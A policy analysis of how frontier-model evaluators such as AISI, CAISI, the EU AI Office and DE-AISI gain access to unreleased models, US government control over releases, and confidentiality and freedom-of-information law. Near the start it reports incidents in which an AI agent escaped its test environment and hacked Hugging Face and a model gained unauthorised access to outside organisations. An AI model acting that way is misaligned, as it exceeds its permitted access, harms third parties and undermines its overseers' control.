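The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests were mostly about copyright. The Commission sent its security questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to others with whom it was already in close contact.

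One of those security questions was how much access the developers give to outside evaluators. The Commission can therefore use its powers to check on voluntary testing without running any tests itself. For example, it could find out how many days Apollo or AISI had with a model, a figure developers often leave out of their system cards.

The Commission then turned to two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies for more information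 in November, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of early December 2026, the Commission has only asked questions and does not appear to have begun a compelled evaluation or fined anyone under these powers. In November, campaigners and researchers were still urging it, in an open letter that Uuk describes, to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalling models.

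Four months is not long, and the AI Office is small for the job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. AISI has over 100 technical staff and no enforcement work. An evaluator with access to a model's weights also needs people who know what to look for in them, so the AI Office could have stronger rights than AISI and still learn less about a model.

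It is also unclear whether the powers cover unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, argues that this leaves a gap, because most duties depend on the developer placing the model on the EU market. The models behind the Hugging Face incident were in internal testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment.

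The implementing regulation allows the Commission to stop a developer from putting a model on the market in urgent cases, which is some evidence that its authority begins before release. But that power requires an apparent breach of the Act, and it might not help with a model that a developer intends to keep for its own use. The legal basis for the EU's powers is weakest for pre-deployment access, which is what evaluators most want.

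### Powers do not follow from legal form

The AI Office has these powers as part of the Commission, not as a separate body. Article 3(47) of the Act defines it as a function of the Commission, and any mention of the office in the Act means the Commission.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is a statutory body with its own legal personality under an EU regulation, but it cannot make an AI developer hand over a model. When it wanted to test Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, it had to negotiate for months.

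The British debate has often treated the two issues as one. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a bill that would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Parliament could do either without the other. Arm's-length status alone would make it harder for a minister to redirect or close the institute, but developers could still refuse access. Binding agreements would let AISI insist on access even if it remained a directorate of the department. Two years later, AISI has neither binding agreements nor arm's-length status. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it should develop work that depends less on early access, such as helping private testing firms become trusted providers.

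The Trump administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews of frontier models but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The president instead signed an order directing agencies to design a voluntary scheme, under which a developer could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".

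Members of Congress have proposed going further:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme of mandatory reviews.
- Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports.
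- The House bill to put CAISI into law, which a committee advanced in June, would not by itself give the centre a right to test anything.

The first two bills would place the new function inside an existing department, so neither pair of senators seems to think compulsory testing needs an independent body. The proposed American penalties are also much smaller than the European ones. At $250,000 a day, Alphabet would have to continue a single violation for roughly a century to owe as much as the EU's maximum fine.

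State laws regulate what developers disclose more than which evaluators they give access to. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. Huxiu notes that an Illinois law goes further by covering developers when they develop a model, not only when they release it. Huxiu also lists annual third-party audits among the ways state law regulates development.

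### Whether enforcement powers make developers share less

A developer that voluntarily shares an unreleased model usually expects the evaluator to find faults that the developer can then fix. If the evaluator can punish the developer, or works closely with someone who can, the same faults may become evidence against it. The developer then has a reason to share less, send everything through its lawyers, or wait until the law forces it to cooperate.

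Germany faces this problem now, because both agencies hosting DE-AISI in its first phase are enforcers. The BSI, the federal cybersecurity authority, covers the security of advanced models, and the BNetzA, the network regulator, covers their safety. The BNetzA recently became the central body for enforcing the AI Act in Germany, and it can call on the Commission's powers where this would help its own supervision. A developer could therefore show a model to DE-AISI voluntarily and later receive a formal request from the Commission.

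Uncertainty about an institute's future role makes this worse. Pralle and colleagues point out that developers find it harder to decide whether to share a model with an institute that only does research today but could be given regulatory work later. The government has already said it will broaden DE-AISI's remit in a second phase. German industry associations want DE-AISI clearly separated from the regulators for this reason, though they also have an ordinary interest in keeping regulators at a distance.

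Pralle and colleagues suggest limiting what DE-AISI passes on to the BSI and the BNetzA to general findings about AI risks that don't concern any one developer. The BSI has helped by stating publicly that the institute will not regulate. But such a limit is hard to keep when the two regulators supply the institute's first staff and premises, because people can't forget what they learned in a previous job.

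A complete separation would also prevent DE-AISI from giving regulators specific warnings. Suppose DE-AISI finds that one company's model can break into a common type of hospital system. The BSI is the authority that most needs to know, and a general statement about AI and hospitals would be of little use to it. A better rule might let DE-AISI pass on specific warnings but forbid regulators from using them as evidence against the developer. Germany could write such a rule whichever legal form it chooses for DE-AISI.

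The fear may be somewhat exaggerated, at least since August 2026, because the Commission can now ask a developer directly for most of what DE-AISI might see. Withholding information from DE-AISI therefore protects a developer only where the Commission wouldn't otherwise know what to ask. That protection still matters to a developer with an embarrassing problem, but less than if DE-AISI were the regulators' only source.

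Supporters of legal powers can also reply that voluntary access covers only the firms that agree to it. CAISI has agreements with five developers, while the Commission could send questions to more than 30. Meta has not signed the EU's code of practice but is still subject to the Act. Christoph adds that the Commission has promised more trust to companies that sign the code, and that the others can expect more requests for information. The powers therefore give developers a reason to cooperate before anyone orders them to. Developers can also withdraw voluntary access, as AISI found in autumn 2026.

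The dispute over access to Mythos is the best available evidence on whether an evaluator's legal powers deter developers from sharing models with it. Anthropic first showed the model in April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. AISI, which has no legal powers, was able to test the preview version. The BSI, which does have them, held talks with Anthropic but could not test the model at that stage, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. This is what we would expect if developers avoid sharing models with evaluators that have legal powers.

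ENISA's experience fits this explanation less well. It doesn't enforce the AI Act, yet it waited about five months for access and received Mythos 5 after version 5.1 was already out. By 1 June, Anthropic had agreed to give it access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that part of the delay after that came from working out how to make the access secure. AISI had already tested several of Anthropic's models, and this probably explains its head start better than its lack of powers. Anthropic may have seen ENISA as an arm of the Commission, but these reports don't show that it did.

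OpenAI's behaviour is stronger evidence against the deterrence argument. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes how OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model a few months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI knew the Commission was its future regulator. It may have wanted to look more cooperative than Anthropic, which was then under pressure over Mythos, but that would still show that a developer can value a regulator's good opinion.

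The threat of compulsion may have helped ENISA get access. While Anthropic was still withholding the model, a Commission spokesman said that once the powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". ENISA got the model by agreement after the powers started. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect.

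On balance, these cases suggest that enforcement powers do not stop developers from cooperating, at least when the regulator governs a market as large as the EU. They are weaker evidence of how candid the developers are. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them too thin. The companies may have held back because they were writing to a regulator, or they might have told a friendly research institute just as little. A comparison with what they told AISI about the same incidents would help settle this, but neither company has published one.

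Germany's DE-AISI will have no powers of its own, and developers could refuse to work with it without losing access to the German market. It therefore has more to lose than the AI Office if developers come to believe it passes information to a regulator. This makes the case for separating it from the BNetzA strong, even though there is only weak evidence that such beliefs deter developers in general from cooperating.

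## When the developer's home government decides who tests

A developer that wants to share a model with an evaluator may not feel free to do so. Most of the leading developers are American, and during 2026 the US government became more involved in deciding who could use their newest models and when. In September, AISI lost early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI because of a White House request to the two companies.

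### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order mainly concerns hacking by models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme for early access. Under the scheme, a developer can ask whether a model it is still working on counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides by applying a threshold based on the classified tests. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model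 for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

Thirty days would be much longer than the week or less that AISI and CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the government could have it for well over a month before the public does. But the order only caps the period at 30 days and sets no minimum.

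The classified tests cover only hacking. AISI also tests whether models help with biological weapons and whether people can monitor the models, so a US review under the order would not replace AISI's work. The order doesn't mention foreign governments. If AISI counted as a trusted partner, it would have to wait until the US government had finished its review.

The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also gives developers no rights they could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that joined the scheme could not sue under the order if the government were still testing on day 40.

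The law firm WilmerHale notes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the order adds classified testing by security agencies to the Commerce Department's earlier arrangements with developers. It advises companies that already have agreements with CAISI to work out how the two fit together. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the scheme, now called the framework, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. TechCentral.ie, citing Axios, reports in *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) that the review applies only to closed models, which their developers tightly control.

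CBS News reported that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### How voluntary the scheme is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, according to Tech Policy Press. To end the dispute, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The government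 lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) states that the company limited the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI got what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

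Officials then began to dictate which companies and other organizations could get early access to the newest models, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. It concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that the export controls, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit its launch two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent may not have been very free. The think tank firmly opposes Trump but accepts that the action against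 Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that Congress never authorised such a system and that developers have no clear way to challenge a decision. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, similarly criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

The administration denies that it approves releases. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes an official who cited the order and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That is a correct reading of the order, in which WilmerHale also found no licence, compulsory test or government veto. But WilmerHale wrote on the day Trump signed the order, before the export controls.

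The licensing clause only prevents anyone from using its section of the order as authority for a licensing system. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so the Commerce Department could take Fable and Mythos off the market without contradicting the order. A developer that receives a "voluntary" request now knows that the government has compulsory powers it can use if the developer refuses.

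"Licensing" still seems slightly too strong a word. A licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal, and it applies to every product of a given kind. The events of the summer show that the US government can stop or narrow a release when it wants to, but that is not quite the same as requiring permission for every release. The distinction matters little to a foreign evaluator, though, because in either case a developer will hesitate to share a model with anyone the White House objects to.

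### How AISI lost its access and got it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September, and AISI had not tested it. According to the Financial Times, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Comparable US organisations did get access.

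At first this looked like Anthropic's own decision. British officials worried that American AI companies were becoming protectionist, but the Cabinet Office pointed out to ITPro that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web suggested that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception.

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British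 Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

By then the three new models were out, so AISI had apparently lost its chance to find problems before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The senior official said the administration wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

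The security reason makes some sense, because if a new model can find flaws in software that US agencies use, those agencies would like to fix them before more people have the model. But AISI is a small group of testers in a close ally's government, and each extra day of waiting delays its warnings to the developer. The reason would be more convincing if the administration had explained what risk AISI's testing added.

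The claim about "every new frontier model" is harder to assess. AISI did pre-release testing of GPT-6 Astra weeks before Politico's report, and OpenAI lists AISI among the outside testers of GPT-5.6. Both facts fit the policy if US agencies had finished with those models first. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access "without running afoul" of the administration. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the change also covers Google DeepMind's unreleased models.

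The usual figure of 17 days for the interruption is the time between the press reports of 24 September and 11 October. The interruption may have been longer, since 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal. Press accounts describe a change of mind in Washington and mention no written guarantee. Two days after the reversal, Conner still treated sharing with foreign governments as an open question under the framework.

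Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" because Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. He thought any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was not serious. The reversal somewhat weakens his argument, because a British minister could change the decision within weeks. But the British government had to use diplomacy to recover access that AISI had previously arranged directly with the developers.

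### What legal form had to do with it

The table shows which evaluators tested the September models before release.

| Model | Evaluator | Country and legal form | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | US nonprofit | Yes, for 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | AISI | UK departmental unit | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | UK departmental unit | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | US nonprofit | Yes |
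| Claude Opus 5.5 | AISI | UK departmental unit | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | AISI | UK departmental unit | Reportedly not |

METR kept its access to Anthropic's models while AISI lost it, and had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol during the government's intervention in June. It published its report (METR, 2026) on the day of the limited launch, after using both the final model and a version it calls "railfree". A private American evaluator could apparently keep working while the government restricted other users.

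METR and AISI differ in both nationality and legal form, so we can't tell from comparing them which one mattered. A better comparison is between AISI and the US government's own testers, CAISI and the NSA, which are also parts of government departments. The White House wanted US government testing to come first, so public bodies of broadly the same kind received opposite treatment depending on which government they belonged to.

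The June export controls applied to any foreign national, whatever the employer's legal form, so even METR would have had to deny any foreign staff access to the models.

The September request was different because it concerned one foreign government's institute. A private British evaluator might have been unaffected, either because officials had not thought of private evaluators or because they worried less about them than about another state. One way to test this would be to check whether a private evaluator from outside the United States that asked for Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 in the same weeks got access. Even an evaluator that kept its access would have had little protection, since the White House could have extended the request to cover it with a phone call.

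Belonging to a government also helped AISI, because it had a minister to lobby for it. A small nonprofit would have had to persuade a minister to take up its case. This advantage doesn't depend on being a departmental unit, though. If DE-AISI were a state-owned company, the German government would have much the same reason to lobby for it and much the same influence in Washington.

Some critics concluded that AISI needs legal powers. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law might well have helped in September, because it would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to turn down a mere request. It would have helped much less in June, when Anthropic would have had to break either a US export rule or the British law. A company whose staff,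 offices and servers are mostly in the United States would probably obey the US rule.

Models with published weights are less exposed to this kind of interference, and the US framework reportedly excludes them. But AISI is particularly valuable for testing closed models before release, and that still requires developers that feel free to give it access.

Legal form probably matters more for CAISI, whose own government made these decisions. The order gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA the leading roles in its new testing scheme, and requires them only to consult CAISI's parent department, Commerce, among others. The president could arrange this without Congress. If Congress had established CAISI and its testing functions by statute, the president could not remove those functions by executive order, though developers might still take their models to the NSA first if the White House asked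 them.

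## Confidentiality and freedom-of-information law

A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model usually has to tell them something about it, which might include its training data, known weaknesses and planned launch date. Rival developers and journalists would like to see this information. The evaluator's legal form matters more for whether the information stays confidential than for access to the model itself, because secrecy and freedom-of-information laws often apply to some kinds of body and not to others.

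### The description at CAISI

At CAISI, the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, protects the description. Federal officers and employees who disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority face a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must be removed from their jobs. The Act covers more than trade secrets in the usual sense, including a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", so it would easily cover the description.

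The Act applies to few people outside the federal government, though. *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice guide for prosecutors, lists the defendant's status as a federal officer or employee among the elements they must prove. Developers also can't enforce the Act themselves, since the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it gives companies no right to sue.

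This matters because the description may not stay at CAISI. Slides by NIST (2026) list the other members of the TRAINS Taskforce as the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security. A memorandum between the Energy and Commerce departments, published by the Department of Energy (2024), also allows NIST to exchange information with the national laboratories "as needed". Contractors run nearly all of those laboratories and employ their scientists, so the Trade Secrets Act would probably not cover them, and their contracts would have to require secrecy instead. A developer worried about leaks should therefore ask who else will receive the description.

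Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal agency must release any record that a member of the public requests unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information "obtained from a person and privileged or confidential" (*Statutory Appendix*, Supreme Court website).

Agencies once had to show that releasing such commercial information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the Supreme Court dropped this test in 2019, overturning more than forty years of precedent. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court replaced it with two factors: whether the company customarily keeps the information confidential, and whether the government gave some assurance that it would do the same. The description should satisfy both, because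 developers guard such details closely and NIST's slides list confidential sharing of test results among the features of CAISI's memoranda.

Exemption 4 by itself permits, but does not require, an agency to withhold information. But the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids officials to release the same information, so CAISI could not give the description to a journalist. If CAISI planned to release it anyway, the developer could ask a court to stop it.

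CAISI's own findings are less protected from disclosure. If CAISI discovers that the model can break into a common type of server, it has produced that finding itself rather than obtained it from the developer. Exemption 4 would cover any part that reveals the developer's secrets, but perhaps not the rest.

A CRADA would fill this gap. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a laboratory obtains from its CRADA partner. It also lets the laboratory protect research results, including from FOIA requests, for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them. The agency can extend this to up to 30 years for information that takes longer to commercialise, such as nuclear technology.

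Frontier developers don't seem to have this protection. NIST's slides list memoranda of understanding with them, but CRADAs and data transfer agreements with METR, SecureBio, RAND and Scale AI. The strongest secrecy rule therefore seems to protect other organisations' private benchmarks rather than developers' models. A developer could reasonably argue that its memorandum counts as a CRADA, because Title 15 defines a CRADA as "any agreement" under which both sides contribute resources to specified research, but it would probably prefer not to have to argue this in court.

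Even a formal CRADA might not protect the description from disclosure in a lawsuit. In a case that the legal research service Midpage (2013) summarises, the company Hitkansut sought information about the US government's CRADAs with private partners. The government withheld the partners' information, claiming a privilege under the CRADA law. The court had to consider whether the law creates such a privilege or only an exemption from FOIA.

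### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

A recent dispute over the government's own testing rules shows how much FOIA lets agencies withhold. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for pre-release model reviews and would share the details only with participating companies. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau for the framework's text, its participation terms, its participants' names and its legal basis.

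Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that the information would go stale within weeks, because developers release new models every few weeks and the government applies the framework anew to each one. It added that independent evaluators had published a detailed analysis of the Hugging Face incident about six weeks after it happened, but could not find out whether the government's framework tests for that kind of failure. Protect Democracy said it was not seeking classified information, and cited a White House official who had reportedly called the framework unclassified. Also on 1 September, it filed papers supporting a preliminary injunction, which Allen (2026) lists in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

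The first records arrived quickly, with 132 pages from the science office by mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all the pages were blacked out and that they revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October ONCD replied for all four defendants that it was withholding every relevant record, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). There were 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

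- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. ONCD cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government identified on its legal authority. ONCD withheld it under the exemption for deliberations and legal advice.
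- The other 28 records are messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. ONCD cited national security and the 2015 law again, along with exemption 4, because officials had drawn the names from developers' confidential customer lists.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

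The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or the official may have been speaking loosely, but the government should explain the change to the court. Exemption 4 fits the partner lists better, since companies do keep their customers' names private. Oddly, though, if the government approves an evaluator as a trusted partner, even that fact may count as the developer's commercial secret.

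Because of the lawsuit, the public now knows the framework's length and date, and that the messages about partners continued until at least 17 September. A requester could not have got even that from a nonprofit, which has no duty to answer. But FOIA is often slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 financial year. ONCD took 12 weeks to refuse this request, even with a lawsuit under way.

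### The description at AISI

AISI belongs to a ministry, so anyone can request its records from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The department normally has 20 working days to reply. Four exemptions matter most for the description:

- Section 41 covers information that someone else supplied in confidence, if they could sue over its release.
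- Section 43 covers trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests.
- Section 24 covers information that the department needs to withhold to safeguard national security.
- Section 23 covers anything that comes from or relates to the security and intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

The exemptions in sections 23 and 41 are absolute, so the department does not have to weigh secrecy against the public interest. A court would still consider the public interest when deciding whether someone could sue for breach of confidence. Under sections 24 and 43 the department must weigh the two, and a dissatisfied requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

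Section 41 would cover the developer's description but not AISI's own test results, which nobody else supplied. To withhold the results, the department would have to rely mainly on section 43, or on section 24 if they concerned national security. A requester could argue that the public should know about a dangerous ability in a model already on sale. As in the US, the law protects what the developer says about its model better than the evaluator's findings. Joint work with GCHQ is an exception, because section 23 could cover all of it.

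If the description leaks, the Official Secrets Act 1989 may not apply. The Act covers disclosures by civil servants and government contractors, but only on certain subjects, mainly security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime. The maximum sentence is two years. An AISI employee who told a journalist the launch date would probably break their employment terms and a duty of confidence, but not the Act. An employee who revealed that the model could defeat a particular military system might well commit an offence under it. The US Trade Secrets Act would cover both disclosures.

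Parliament replaced the older Official Secrets Acts with the National Security Act 2023, which covers commercial secrets. Anyone who obtains or discloses a trade secret on behalf of a foreign power, or to benefit one, faces up to 14 years in prison. The offence applies equally to officials and to the staff of nonprofits and companies.

AISI could also lawfully send the description to the United States. It has a memorandum with CAISI, according to NIST's slides, and any document it sent to CAISI under that memorandum could become a US agency record. Someone could then request the document under FOIA, although the US exemptions would probably cover it.

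### The description at the AI Office

The AI Office can compel a developer to hand over the description, so the developer cannot make confidentiality a condition of cooperating. But Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets, source code and other business information confidential. Outside experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model therefore have the same duty as its officials, whether they work for a company or a nonprofit.

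Article 78 also allows the authorities to request only data that they strictly need, and requires them to protect it against hacking and delete it once they no longer need it. They can share it with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The confidentiality rule has exceptions for whistleblowers and journalists, taken from EU trade secrets law.

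The AI Act sets no penalty for an official who leaks. The EU treaties bind EU staff to secrecy even after they leave, and the Commission can discipline or dismiss those who break this duty. National criminal law may also apply. The American rule is more direct because it specifies an offence and a prison term.

Any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for documents under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in release.

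In some competition investigations, the EU's courts allow the Commission to presume that the whole file is confidential without examining each document. The courts could extend this presumption to evaluations under the AI Act, which also involve business secrets that companies are compelled to disclose. The AI Office's findings would then be about as hard to obtain as the developer's description.

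### Statutory bodies and state-owned companies

Freedom-of-information laws cover departmental units automatically. For other legal forms, coverage depends on how the legislature has defined a public body.

| Country | Departmental unit | Statutory body | State-owned company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | Covered | Usually covered if part of the executive branch | Usually covered if the government controls it | Not covered |
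| UK | Covered | Covered if the 2000 Act lists it | Covered if public bodies own all of it | Covered only if a minister designates it |
| Germany (federal) | Covered | Covered | Covered so far as an authority uses it for public-law tasks | Same rule as for a company |

A legislature can create a public body without making it subject to freedom-of-information law. The UK Parliament did this with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. It created ARIA by an act of 2022 but did not add it to the list of bodies covered by the Freedom of Information Act. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, is also a statutory body and is on the list. Ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small agency. Opposition politicians and transparency campaigners replied that the public should be able to see how ARIA spends its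 money. People can still request information about ARIA from its sponsoring department.

Parliament could turn AISI into a statutory body and leave it off the list of bodies covered by the Freedom of Information Act. This would add little protection for the developer's description, which section 41 of the Act already protects well. It would mostly hide AISI's own findings, which the public has the strongest reason to see. Developers might prefer this, but it seems unjustified unless they were refusing to share models for fear of information requests, and there is little sign of that.

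A British state-owned company would be subject to freedom-of-information law unless it had at least one private shareholder, and even then ministers could designate it as a body the law covers. Its staff would not be civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act would apply to them mainly when they worked as government contractors. That would probably include most of an evaluator's work for a ministry.

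The choice of legal form also makes less difference in Germany than it might appear. If DE-AISI became a GmbH, people would send requests to the federal authority that used it for public tasks, though they could dispute whether voluntary model testing is such a task. Germany's Freedom of Information Act, which the governing coalition has planned to reform, lets an authority release business secrets only if their owner consents, and this protects the description whichever form the government chooses.

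German criminal law is similarly flexible about legal form. An official who reveals a business secret faces up to a year in prison, and the term "official" includes people who perform public administration tasks in a body of any organisational form. Research into AI models may not count as public administration, but the government could reduce this uncertainty by having the institute's staff give a formal undertaking that puts them under the same criminal rule.

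Article 78 may not cover DE-AISI, because the institute is not meant to enforce the AI Act. The article would cover the BNetzA, which is meant to enforce the Act. A developer should therefore ask DE-AISI for a written promise of confidentiality.

### The description at a nonprofit

A nonprofit evaluator such as METR has no duty to answer freedom-of-information requests. Its non-disclosure agreement with the developer sets who may see the description, how long it must stay secret and what the evaluator may say publicly. The agreement can be stricter than any of the laws above. For example, it could allow only three named employees to read the description, and only on the developer's computers.

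If the nonprofit breaks the agreement, the developer can also sue for damages or for an order against further disclosure. Trade secrets law gives it similar rights. An employee who deliberately steals a trade secret to benefit someone else can face up to ten years in a US prison, compared with a maximum of one year under the Trade Secrets Act. A careless leak would usually be a matter only for the civil courts.

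A non-disclosure agreement does not override a court order. If someone sued a developer over harm from its model, they could subpoena METR's notes on that model. US judges can block or narrow a subpoena that would expose a trade secret, and non-disclosure agreements often require the evaluator to warn the developer so that it can object. Congress can also subpoena a nonprofit.

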